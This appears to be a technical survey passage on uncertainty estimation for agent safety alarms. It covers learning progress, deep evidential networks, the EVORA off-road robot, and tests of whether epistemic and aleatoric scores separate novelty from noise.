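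Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend ignoring the sign of learning progress. They argue that exploration should increase when errors rise, whether because the task has changed or because the agent is forgetting it. People behave similarly. In an experiment they cite, exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task. An alarm that used the absolute value would cover both coin swaps, but it would still need enough outcomes to measure a change in the average error.

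Learning progress is undefined for a frozen model because the model has no later version. Hou and colleagues' formula would still give a number, because the error network could still predict the frozen model's usual error. That number would only indicate whether the current error was unusually large or small, much like the noise-corrected prediction errors described earlier.

A learning-progress score near zero does not prove that a state is random. Oudeyer and colleagues count situations as unlearnable if they are too complex for the robot or if it cannot perceive their causes, and these situations produce no progress, just like pure noise. A curious robot saves time by moving on from them, but a safety alarm that ignored them would fail to report a gap in the model.

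### Sorting alarms after they fire

Learning progress is more useful for investigating alarms that another detector has raised. Suppose an ensemble or distillation alarm stops a robot in front of something unfamiliar. Engineers could collect observations under supervision, train a copy of the world model on some of them, and compare the copy with the original on the rest. They should leave the original model and its alarm unchanged during the test, because retraining them could silence the alarm before anyone had checked the reward.

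The comparison needs separate test observations because a network can memorize random outcomes and appear to improve. Testing both models on the same outcomes also cancels the noise floor, although some chance variation remains. Suppose the original predicts 0.5 for the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the copy has learned to predict 0.9. The expected improvement is 0.16 per toss, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so about 20 test tosses, in addition to those used to train the copy, would put the average improvement three standard errors above zero.

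| Original model's error | Error after study | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High | Lower | The model had something to learn |
| High | Still high | The outcome is random, the model is too weak, or a sensor or some training data are missing |
| Low | Still low | The state is familiar, or the model extrapolated correctly |

Clear improvement is good evidence that a gap in the model triggered the alarm. If the model doesn't improve, engineers need to test further before dismissing the alarm as noise, for example by training for longer, using a larger model or adding a sensor. Kim and colleagues' warning about short comparisons also applies, because a difficult pattern could look random over a short period.

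The last row includes the new door whose outcome the model predicted by luck. Further study doesn't improve the model's predictions there, but nobody has checked whether the reward is right beyond the door. Sorting alarms by progress can therefore help engineers decide what to do about the model, but a person still has to decide whether the agent may continue.

Collecting the observations can also be dangerous. Engineers can safely toss an unfamiliar coin hundreds of times, but they would have to study lava from a distance, in a simulator or with an expendable robot. The experiments described here tested learning progress as a guide to exploration, so it is still unknown how well it would sort real alarms.

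## Deep evidential uncertainty: one network that reports both kinds

Deep evidential methods use a single network that outputs a prediction and estimates of both kinds of uncertainty. Ensembles need several networks, and learning progress needs at least two versions of one network. The evidential alarm score is computed from the input alone, in one pass through the network.

An ordinary network that predicts a coin toss outputs one number, the probability of heads. An evidential network outputs a distribution over the possible values of that probability. A narrow distribution around one half represents a coin known to be fair, while a flat distribution represents a coin whose bias could be anything.

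### Evidence for each class

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the version for classification in 2018. As Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, the network outputs a number eₖ, zero or greater, for each of K possible classes. This number is called the evidence for the class. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over sets of probabilities:

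αₖ = eₖ + 1, and S is the sum of all the αₖ

predicted probability of class k = αₖ / S

uncertainty = K / S

The evidence acts like a count of past observations. If a coin has evidence of 500 for heads and 500 for tails, S is 1,002, the uncertainty is 0.002 and the mutual information is 0.0007 bits. With no evidence, S is 2, the uncertainty is 1 and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. These mutual information values are the exact figures for the familiar coin and the new one.

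But the network isn't given these counts, so it has to learn how much evidence to output from a loss that averages the squared error over the predicted distribution. For misclassified examples, the loss also penalizes departures from a flat distribution.

### Four outputs for a numerical prediction

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to numbers. They assume that the outcome is Gaussian with an unknown mean μ and an unknown variance σ². For each input, the network outputs four numbers:

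- γ is the predicted outcome.
- ν is the number of "virtual observations" behind the estimate of the mean.
- α measures the evidence behind the estimate of the variance.
- β sets the scale of the variance.

The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β. For a given σ², the mean μ follows a Gaussian centred on γ with variance σ²/ν. This leads to two simple formulas:

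aleatoric uncertainty = average of σ² = β / (α − 1)

epistemic uncertainty = variance of μ = β / (ν(α − 1))

The epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by ν, just as the average of ten measurements has a tenth of the variance of a single measurement.

To train the network, Amini and colleagues average over all possible values of μ and σ². The overall prediction for the outcome y is then a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its centre is γ, α controls the weight of its tails, and its squared width is:

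w² = β(1 + ν) / (να)

The loss is the surprise under this prediction plus a penalty on evidence:

loss = −log p(y) + λ |y − γ| (2ν + α)

The penalty lowers the evidence where predictions are wrong. Setting its weight λ to zero makes the network overconfident, and setting it too high inflates the uncertainty.

Amini and colleagues trained a network on a noisy cubic curve between −4 and 4, and its epistemic uncertainty grew outside that range. On nine standard datasets, the method predicted about as accurately as an ensemble of five networks, and its predicted probabilities fit the outcomes as well or better. It took about 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with 3.3 to 3.8 for the ensemble.

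### Equal evidence, different noise

Suppose the network outputs ν = 10 in both rooms of the earlier example. The noise variance is 0.01 in the quiet room and 1 in the noisy one, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.001 in the quiet room and 0.1 in the noisy one. An alarm with a threshold of 0.01 would fire on every step in the noisy room and never in the quiet room, although the evidence is the same. The noisy room would need more than 100 virtual observations to silence the alarm, while in the quiet room a single one would be enough. (Ensemble variance has the same fault.)

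Dividing the epistemic part by the aleatoric part gives 1/ν, which is 0.1 in both rooms. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) propose the square root of this ratio as the epistemic score in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*. This score separates novelty from noise only if ν reflects how much the network has learned about a state, and they show that the loss does not ensure this.

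### Why the loss does not determine ν

The surprise term depends on the four outputs only through the t-distribution, which has a centre, a width and a tail weight. Of these, ν affects only the width, and β affects it too. The network can therefore change ν and adjust β to compensate, without changing its prediction at all. With α = 2 and w² = 1, for example, these three settings fit any data equally well:

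| ν | β | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The data determine the total of 2 but not how it divides into the two kinds.

The evidence penalty does not solve this problem either. Whenever the prediction has any error, a smaller ν reduces the penalty, so the loss is lowest when ν approaches zero and β shrinks to match, regardless of the data. A fully trained network would therefore classify all the uncertainty as ignorance.

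In practice, training stops long before that. Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic-curve experiment 50 times and tracked the outputs during training. Where the early errors were large, the penalty pushed ν down quickly. As the predictions improved, the push weakened and ν changed little. The final value of ν therefore mostly reflects how fast the network learned each part of the curve, which is related to ignorance but doesn't measure it.

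The network also split the uncertainty incorrectly between the two kinds. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7. The width w was close to 3, so most of the noise ended up in the epistemic estimate.

Uneven noise makes the problem worse for an alarm. In a noisy state, errors stay large however well the network has learned the average, so the penalty keeps pushing ν down. Meinert and colleagues tested this on data with a narrow peak in the middle and ten times as much noise on one side as on the other. The epistemic estimate differed between the two sides, although the data were equally dense on both. Even an alarm based on 1/ν could therefore fire in a state that is familiar but noisy.

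### What the loss favours

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) makes a more general argument about evidential classification. Training data contain outcomes, such as whether a coin landed heads or tails, but never the right distribution over the coin's possible biases. That distribution can therefore be scored only by how well it predicts outcomes, and spreading it out makes the predictions worse.

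Suppose a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, and the network's distribution over the coin's bias has mean 0.7 and standard deviation s. The squared error averaged over this distribution is s² larger than the squared error of predicting exactly 0.7. Training therefore drives s to zero, and the network outputs complete certainty about the bias after only ten tosses.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a flat distribution. The weight then largely determines the reported uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues simulated ten tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best-scoring distribution, which could range from 0 bits (complete certainty) to 9.97 bits (a flat distribution). The entropy was 0 bits for λ = 0.00001, 7.4 bits for λ = 0.1 and 9.96 bits for λ = 10.

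In the same simulation, the distribution did narrow as the tosses accumulated, at the rate one would expect if the penalty applied once to the whole record. Standard training applies it to every example, so its total weight grows along with the data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the consequence. They point out an error in the proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which give a distribution concentrated on a single point the wrong entropy, but reach a similar conclusion by another route. For several common versions of the loss, the best distribution is a Dirichlet with parameters:

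αₖ = 1 + pₖ / λ

Here pₖ is the true probability of class k. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so the total evidence is always 1/λ. With λ = 0.01, a fair coin gets an epistemic score of 0.007 bits, the correct value after a hundred tosses, even if the network has trained on a million. Shen and colleagues confirmed this with image classifiers. As the training set grew, accuracy rose but the epistemic score hardly changed. The aleatoric score also varied with λ, although it should depend only on the data.

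In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh datasets of the same size and used the spread of the predictions as a reference for the uncertainty that an evidential network should report. The evidential networks' reported uncertainty differed from this reference at every sample size, most clearly in the half of the input range that had no training data. Changing λ hardly helped. According to the paper, the penalty sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples as a whole, which need not match what the network has learned about any of them.

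The reference can also fail in the empty half of the range, where the networks, like the members of an ensemble, can agree and still be wrong. Jürgens and colleagues do not present the reference as the true uncertainty.

### Whether a ranking is enough

As with ensembles, an alarm only needs to score unfamiliar states higher than familiar ones, even if the number of bits is wrong. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential methods often detect unfamiliar inputs well. Meinert and colleagues also consider the method a valuable heuristic if the system responds to high uncertainty just by passing the decision to a person.

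In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) built an evidential network that predicts which search results people will click on. They show that their loss is lowest when the predicted distributions have no spread, but still defend the method as a useful approximation.

This reply answers the complaint that the score does not vanish with infinite data. A constant low score in familiar states does not harm an alarm with a fixed threshold, although the alarm cannot distinguish a state seen ten times from one seen a million times. The reply does not answer the complaint about noise, because a familiar noisy state may have less evidence than a familiar quiet one, which changes how the states rank.

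Good rankings can also come from an estimate of noise. Meinert and colleagues re-examined a test by Amini and colleagues in which a network estimates distances from a single photograph. The original epistemic score was almost identical to the width w, which is closer to an estimate of noise. An ordinary network that predicted only a mean and a variance also separated familiar from unfamiliar photographs. Longer training made its variance better at detecting unfamiliar photographs but less accurate as an estimate of the noise.

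### Repairs and what they cost

Meinert and colleagues suggest dividing the error in the evidence penalty by w, so that large errors in noisy states lower ν less. Combined with a simpler Gaussian loss, this made the epistemic estimate symmetric in the test with the narrow peak. On the cubic curve, however, results with the simpler loss varied considerably more between training runs. They also say they cannot fix the underlying ambiguity.

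*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) addresses a different problem, which is that the network cannot learn from examples where uncertainty is very high, because the signal that adjusts it fades to zero. The paper adds a term to the loss that restores learning. Engineers then have one more term to balance, and it does not address the ambiguity in ν.

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single network, which leaves out uncertainty about the network's own weights. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting epistemic score fell as the amount of data grew, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images. The alarm still needs only one pass per step, but engineers have to train the whole ensemble first. The evidential network can also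 reproduce the ensemble's errors, including agreement where none of the networks has data.

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues published a generalized form of Bayesian updating. Ordinarily, each observation adds 1 to the count for its class. In their version it adds τ, and they show that the usual penalty weight λ equals 1/τ. Their method adjusts τ during training, and the influence of the flat starting distribution changes as evidence accumulates. The table shows how well the uncertainty score separated photographs like those in the training set from two other sets, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

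| Method | House numbers | Other everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidential classification | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| Best earlier variant | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| Bayesian generalization | 92.6 ± 6.0 | 85.4 ± 5.1 |

The generalization did better than the earlier variant on house numbers and slightly worse on the other objects, and its results varied more between runs. It also adds two constants that engineers have to choose. Liu and colleagues accept that the score does not fall to zero with infinite data. They reinterpret it as uncertainty about the class probabilities for a fixed network, separate from uncertainty about the network itself. This gives the score a clearer meaning, but they no longer claim that it measures everything the network has not learned. When they corrupted images, an ensemble's epistemic score followed a different trend from theirs.

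### Why evidence should fall in new places

The loss applies only to inputs in the training data, so it doesn't require the evidence to be low elsewhere. In a new state, the network extrapolates the evidence. On the cubic curve, the evidence fell outside the training range, possibly because the steep ends were harder to learn and the downward trend continued beyond them. A curve that was steep in the middle and flat at the ends might make the evidence rise as the inputs became less familiar.

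Some methods train the network to output a flat distribution on examples of unfamiliar inputs. The designer has to supply these examples, and so has to foresee which inputs will be unfamiliar. Shen and colleagues also found that one such method was sensitive to the network architecture.

Density-based methods tie the evidence to how common an input is in the training data. One part of the network turns the input into a list of features z, and another estimates their probability density. The evidence is then:

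eₖ = N × density(z) × predicted probability of class k

Here N is a fixed budget of evidence. Unlike ordinary evidence outputs, a probability density cannot be high everywhere, because it has to add up to 1 over all possible features.

This guarantee applies only to the features, so lava that has the same features as dirt receives the same evidence. Density estimates can also be poor when there are many features. Shen and colleagues found that density estimates may perform badly even with a moderate number of features, and that density-based methods had no clear advantage on real images.

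### Evidential scores on the four test cases

The table compares ideal evidence, which counts real observations, with the two kinds that networks produce. The middle column assumes a network that minimizes one of the losses covered by Shen and colleagues' formula, with λ = 0.01.

| Situation | Ideal evidence | Evidence output directly | Evidence from density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fair coin | 0.0007 bits | 0.007 bits | Low |
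| New coin of unknown bias | 0.28 bits | Depends on extrapolation | High if its features look new |
| New state with one fixed outcome | High on first contact | Depends on extrapolation | High if its features look new |
| Familiar coin swapped for a loaded one | 0.0007 bits | 0.007 bits | Low |

All three versions can stay silent for the familiar coin, and all three miss the swap if the model is frozen. If the network keeps learning, direct evidence makes it overconfident about the new coin. Suppose the first toss lands heads and the network trains until it fits this result as well as the loss allows. The formula then gives evidence of 100 for heads and none for tails, as if the coin had landed heads a hundred times in a row. The alarm would stop after one toss, before the agent had learned anything reliable about the coin's bias.

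### Off-road driving

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) uses a density-based evidential network to steer robots over rough ground. The network predicts traction, the ratio of a robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. Its inputs are the height of the ground and labels such as "grass" or "bush" that another network assigns to camera images. Two bushes that look alike may give very different traction, so the network predicts a probability for each of a range of traction values.

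The system treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently. For familiar ground with variable traction, the planner assumes a pessimistic value and drives on if the route still looks worthwhile. If traction is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the average is 0.5, but the average over the worst 80% of cases is 0.4, and the planner can use this lower figure. For unfamiliar ground, the traction forecast itself is unreliable, so the planner adds a large penalty to routes that cross it. (Whether known risk should also set off an alarm is a separate question.)

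To identify unfamiliar ground, Cai and colleagues compute a confidence score from the density of the network's features:

confidence = (density − lowest density in training) / (highest − lowest density in training)

With a threshold of 0, the system rejects only ground whose features are less common than any in the training data. This alarm uses the density directly, so it does not depend on a learned ν.

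On artificial terrain where the unfamiliar regions were known, the density score had an area under the curve of 0.83. Training the density and traction estimates separately, with a loss that ignored the amount of evidence, reduced this to 0.67, although results varied widely between runs.

Cai and colleagues then built a simulation from data gathered in two forests, training in one and testing in the other. They chose two routes that crossed the most difficult unfamiliar ground and ran each ten times per threshold. Raising the threshold improved the success rate by up to 30%, and at 0.75 nearly every run succeeded. But the robot took longer to arrive, and a threshold that high also rejects some of the ground in the training data.

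They also tested a four-legged robot outdoors after training on five minutes of walking. The test area had much taller vegetation than the training area. Over three round trips with a threshold of 0, the robot avoided the tall vegetation and reached its goals without help. When it ignored the density score, it took longer and sometimes got stuck until a person steered it free.

Separately, it helped to assume worse-than-average traction on familiar ground. On an indoor track, a small car had to choose between a shortcut through artificial vegetation and a longer detour. Planning with the worst 80% of traction values gave the fastest times, and the car completed all five trials. When it planned with average traction, it turned too late for the shortcut.

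These results support handling the two kinds of uncertainty separately, but the outdoor test of the alarm was small, and the tests measured whether robots reached their goals, not how many unfamiliar places the alarm missed. The alarm also depends on the network that labels the terrain. Cai and colleagues warn that the system may fail if a new place looks too different, for example because of the light or the season. If the network labelled lava as dirt and the ground was at a familiar height, the density score would be high and the robot would keep driving.

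## Tests of whether the scores keep noise and novelty apart

Ensembles and evidential networks both produce an epistemic score for ignorance and an aleatoric score for chance. To check that the scores measure different things, a tester can change one kind of uncertainty and hold the other fixed. The epistemic score should rise when the situation becomes less familiar and stay flat when the tester only adds noise. The aleatoric score should do the reverse.

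In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) call a score consistent if it changes with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure, and orthogonal if it does not change with the other kind. They point out that consistency alone is not enough to show that a score separates noise from unfamiliarity. Total uncertainty rises with both, so it would pass a consistency test as a measure of either.

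We can apply this test to an exact calculation using the coins from earlier sections, where every bias is equally likely before the first toss.

| Coin | Mutual information (epistemic) | Average entropy (aleatoric) |
|---|---|---|
| New, not yet tossed | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 100 heads in 100 tosses | 0.006 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 50 heads in 100 tosses | 0.007 bits | 0.99 bits |

The mutual information is almost the same for the two familiar coins, so noise hardly affects it. But the aleatoric score depends on familiarity. It starts at 0.72 bits for both coins, then falls for one and rises for the other as the tosses accumulate. Wimmer and colleagues explain that the learner averages over every process it still considers possible, so its aleatoric score is only an estimate of the true noise and changes as it learns. Even with exact Bayesian calculation, then, only the epistemic score passes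 the test, though that is the score an alarm needs.

### Varying the data and the noise

De Jong and colleagues ran the test on image classifiers and on smaller sets of wine measurements and brain signals. In one experiment, they retrained the classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data. In the other, they kept all the data but scrambled between 0% and 100% of the labels. They then measured how closely each score followed the classifier's error rate.

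A single error score summarizes the results, with 0 meaning perfect separation. Scores based on entropy and mutual information averaged 0.36 to 0.46 across the four datasets, depending on how the classifier produced its varied predictions. An alternative method, in which the network predicts a variance for its own raw outputs, averaged 0.51 to 0.73.

The clearest result came from an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows the absolute value of each correlation.

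| Score | When the amount of data varied | When the label noise varied |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.974 (ideal: 1) | 0.015 (ideal: 0) |
| Aleatoric | 0.947 (ideal: 0) | 0.999 (ideal: 1) |

As with the coins, the epistemic score passed and the aleatoric score failed.

The result was much worse for three networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Their epistemic scores were very low, and both unwanted correlations exceeded 0.9. The same problem could occur in robotics, where engineers may fine-tune every member of an ensemble from one pretrained policy, as Römer and colleagues did.

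These correlations do not show how large an effect is. An epistemic score that rose in a straight line from 0.0010 to 0.0011 as noise increased would count as a complete failure, even though the change would be too small to affect any alarm. The experiments also used averages over whole test sets, and De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good separation on average does not guarantee it for individual inputs. Shrinking the training set makes everything less familiar at once, whereas an alarm has to pick out one unfamiliar state among many familiar ones.

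### Correlation between the two scores

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested nineteen methods, twelve of which could provide both an epistemic and an aleatoric score, and compared the scores image by image. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between a method's two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

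De Jong and colleagues object that such correlations do not prove failure. If ambiguous photographs are also rare in the training data, even two perfect scores would be correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues had already estimated that ImageNet itself accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

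This pair supports using separate tools for noise and novelty, but a low correlation is not enough, since a random number would also correlate weakly with everything. The Mahalanobis score was best at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones, but it was the only method tuned on those corruptions, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers made them one level stronger.

The two studies are compatible, because an aleatoric score that responds to both noise and unfamiliarity will correlate with an epistemic score that responds only to unfamiliarity. Mucsányi and colleagues also started from pretrained networks for ImageNet, and de Jong and colleagues suspect that this affected the separation on that dataset.

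### How the scores become entangled

The usual formulas calculate both scores from the same predictions, so a change in how cautiously the networks predict moves uncertainty from one score to the other. Suppose two networks classify an unfamiliar animal as a cat or a dog. If one gives "cat" a probability of 95% and the other 5%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.71 bits are epistemic. If they give 60% and 40% instead, the total is still 1 bit, but the epistemic part is only 0.03 bits. The networks still favour different answers, but the formula counts nearly all the uncertainty as noise.

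The total also has an upper limit, which is 1 bit for two possible outcomes. If every network predicts an even chance, the aleatoric part is the full 1 bit and the epistemic part is zero. An alarm based on the epistemic part would then not go off, even if the state is new.

Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons to test how the scores responded to unfamiliar inputs. Only the epistemic score should have risen, but both scores rose with an ensemble. Almost only the epistemic score rose with a Laplace approximation, which estimates how far one network's weights could vary and still fit the data.

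They also showed the classifiers nearly square rectangles. The ensemble treated most of the extra uncertainty as aleatoric, as the researchers expected, while the Laplace approximation treated most of it as epistemic. The training rectangles were clearly tall or clearly wide, so near-squares were both ambiguous and unfamiliar, and it is hard to say which method was right.

### Objections to mutual information

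Wimmer and colleagues also list properties that a good epistemic score should have, and argue that mutual information lacks several of them. They object to its low score for complete ignorance, and to the way it changes when a belief shifts but stays equally wide. For example, if a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the mutual information is 0.039 bits, but for the equally wide range from 0 to 0.4 it is 0.068 bits.

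They further claim that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same average. This is wrong because spreading the belief leaves the entropy of the average prediction unchanged and lowers the average entropy, so mutual information, which is the difference between the two, can only grow. Their example doesn't support the claim because it compares two beliefs with different averages.

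*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes an alternative based on variance. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) adopt it in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. For each possible label, it splits the total as follows:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

p is the probability that one setting of the model's parameters assigns to the label, and p̄ is the average of p over all settings. The average on the right is the aleatoric part, and the variance is the epistemic part.

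Grünefeld and colleagues write that this version avoids the objections. It gives the two equally wide ranges the same score, 0.013. But the coin with either two heads or two tails scores 0.25 and the completely unknown coin only 0.083, so complete ignorance still does not get the highest score.

Variance also does worse than mutual information when only the noise changes. After a hundred tosses, the variance for the coin that landed heads half the time is about 26 times that for the coin that always landed heads, although the agent has seen both equally often. The mutual information for the two coins differs by less than a fifth. Alamri and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the choice of loss, because using surprise as the loss leads to mutual information and using squared error leads to variance. Mutual information is the better choice here for an alarm that has to ignore noise,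 even though it violates the rule about moving a belief.

### Questions with several right answers

Scrambled labels are an artificial kind of noise. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) studied a natural kind by asking language models questions with more than one correct answer, such as the name of a princess in *Frozen*. They estimated how often each answer should occur by counting supporting statements in Wikipedia, which gave 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. They defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its answer probabilities from these estimates.

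By this definition, a model that answers "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33% has no epistemic uncertainty, although the entropy of its answers is 0.91 bits. A model that answers "Elsa" 95% of the time has an entropy of only 0.29 bits but an epistemic uncertainty of 0.56 bits.

The table shows how often each score correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty. Guessing would give 0.50. The ensemble consisted of three different language models, and the ranges cover different models and versions.

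| Questions | Mutual information in the ensemble | Entropy of one model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer (TriviaQA) | 0.85–0.87 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Often several right answers (MAQA*) | 0.50–0.51 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Often several right answers (AmbigQA*) | 0.58–0.60 | 0.57–0.67 |

Tomov and colleagues prove why the scores work when there is only one right answer. In that case, the epistemic uncertainty is the model's surprise at that answer. If the model spreads its probability widely, every answer, including the right one, gets little, so the surprise must be high. High mutual information also requires a spread-out average prediction, so it implies high surprise too. When there are several right answers, however, a spread-out prediction may be exactly correct.

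In one of their examples, each member of an ensemble puts all its probability on a different answer, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. But if the answers are equally likely, the average prediction is perfect and the epistemic uncertainty, as they define it, is zero.

An alarm could be right to fire in this case, because each member has learned only one of the answers and their average is correct by luck. Tomov and colleagues measure how wrong the combined prediction is, while a novelty alarm should measure whether training covered the situation. Their results are strong evidence against using mutual information to find mistaken answers to ambiguous questions, but weaker evidence about using it to detect novelty, because the study did not vary the questions' familiarity separately from their ambiguity.

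### Building the two parts separately

Some recent methods try to avoid entanglement by calculating the two scores in different parts of the system. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) introduces CREDENCE, a text classifier that first judges simple concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then uses those judgments to choose a label. For each concept, it gives a range of probabilities (hence "credal") instead of a single value.

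Five small networks, all attached to the same frozen language model, each assign a probability to every concept. The range runs from the lowest of these probabilities to the highest, and their variance is the epistemic score. The aleatoric score comes from a separate output, which learns from human annotators to predict how often people will be unable to agree or decide.

On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric score correlated at 0.785 with how often annotators marked a concept as unknown, compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. The epistemic score correlated at about 0.29 with the classifier's errors, compared with 0.19 for a similar ensemble without the special design. On a dataset of 28 emotions, both correlations were much lower, at about 0.2 for the aleatoric score and 0.1 for the epistemic score.

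Mukherjee and colleagues also changed one part at a time. Without the separate aleatoric output, the aleatoric correlation fell from 0.785 to 0.356, but the epistemic one stayed at about 0.29. Increasing the number of small networks from three to fifteen raised the epistemic correlation from 0.19 to 0.31 and left the aleatoric one almost unchanged.

They conclude that the two scores cannot become equivalent because different parameters produce them. This does not follow, because both scores use the same features from the frozen language model, and an unfamiliar text could raise both. The main experiments mostly compared each score with its own target, which tests consistency. They did not add noise to familiar texts or introduce unfamiliar kinds of text, so the evidence for orthogonality is incomplete.

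Most agents have no annotators, so the method would also need a substitute for their disagreement. An agent could repeat the same action in the same state and record how much the outcomes vary, but only in states it can safely revisit. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the aleatoric output without annotator disagreement, the best correlation was 0.523.

### An exact split and a correct ranking

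Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that no method can split the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. They cite the high correlations found by Mucsányi and colleagues, which someone could attribute to poor approximations, but they also give theoretical arguments that are harder to dismiss.

Noise and limited data both widen the range that a simple linear model predicts for the next outcome, but their contributions do not simply add up. In the simplest case, where the model estimates only an average from n observations with noise σ, the width is proportional to σ√(1 + 1/n). Having few observations therefore widens the range more when those observations are noisier.

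The other argument is that a learner who does not know the process also does not know how random it is. The new coin, for example, has an aleatoric score of 0.72 bits, but its true noise could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and no formula can determine it before the first toss.

Kirchhof and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the practical task. They describe a system that declines to answer if an input is too far from the training data or if the classifier's prediction is too uncertain, without labelling either check epistemic or aleatoric. They accept that the two terms are still useful for explaining a method's purpose and for choosing which data to collect during training.

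An alarm only needs unfamiliar states to score above the threshold and familiar ones, noisy or quiet, to score below it, so the scores don't have to separate noise from novelty exactly. The new coin's epistemic score is about 400 times that of the coin tossed a thousand times. Even if noise wrongly multiplied the familiar coin's score by ten, a threshold could still separate the two.

The formula in the section on ensembles shows that mutual information ranks states perfectly by familiarity when the noise is Gaussian and known. The arguments of Kirchhof and colleagues do not rule this out, but they show that the ranking is at risk in states the agent has never visited. The agent knows least about the noise in those states, and overestimating it can lower the score enough for an alarm to miss them.

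### From classifiers to agents

The problems caused by hedging and by the upper limit on total uncertainty follow from the formulas, so they affect any agent that predicts probabilities for a fixed set of outcomes. The measured correlations are less likely to carry over to other settings. Even between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the ranking of methods differed substantially on nine of the thirteen tasks that Mucsányi and colleagues tested. An agent also chooses its own data, so if its policy avoids unpredictable places, those places will be both noisy and unfamiliar. Ordinary experience will then not show whether noise or unfamiliarity raised the score.

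In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) require that an agent's epistemic uncertainty fall as it trains longer in one environment and be higher in very different environments. They added four uncertainty methods to a deep Q-network, an agent that learns how much future reward to expect from each action. They credit evidential networks with meeting both requirements and ensembles with meeting neither, because nothing guarantees that ensemble scores will behave this way.

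However, Charpentier and colleagues created their unfamiliar environments by making the states completely random or by disturbing the states, actions or dynamics. This changes noise and novelty together, so a score that responded only to noise could pass the test. This gap is serious for evidential networks, because Meinert and colleagues found that noise can distort the networks' epistemic score.

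Most of the agent experiments described in earlier sections varied only noise or only novelty. Noisy-TV tests, such as those by Hou and colleagues, measured how well agents explored while their models kept learning. Tests with altered physics or broken sensors measured alarms, but mostly in environments with little familiar randomness.

A more direct test would use four kinds of room: familiar and quiet, familiar and noisy, new and quiet, and new and noisy. The agent would train in the familiar rooms, and the testers would then freeze its model and record the alarm scores in all four. They would repeat this with different noise levels and numbers of training visits, changing one at a time. The hardest comparison is between the new quiet room and the familiar noisy one, because a score that partly measures noise will tend to be higher in the familiar room.

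## Whether an alarm should ignore randomness

Most remedies described so far try to keep an alarm silent when the world is random but familiar. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) describes an early alarm for reinforcement learning agents built on this principle. The alarm measures how much several estimates of the agent's future reward disagree, and fires when the disagreement is more than one standard deviation above its average in training. Sedlmeier and colleagues tested it only in deterministic environments, so their results do not show whether an alarm should ignore randomness.

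The argument that it should has four steps:

1. The alarm exists to catch states where the designed reward may mislead the agent.
2. The designer could take familiar randomness into account when writing the reward.
3. Familiar randomness therefore gives no reason to distrust the reward.
4. Alarms about it are false alarms, and people who get too many of those ignore the detector or switch it off.

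### What a reward tells us about the designer's wishes

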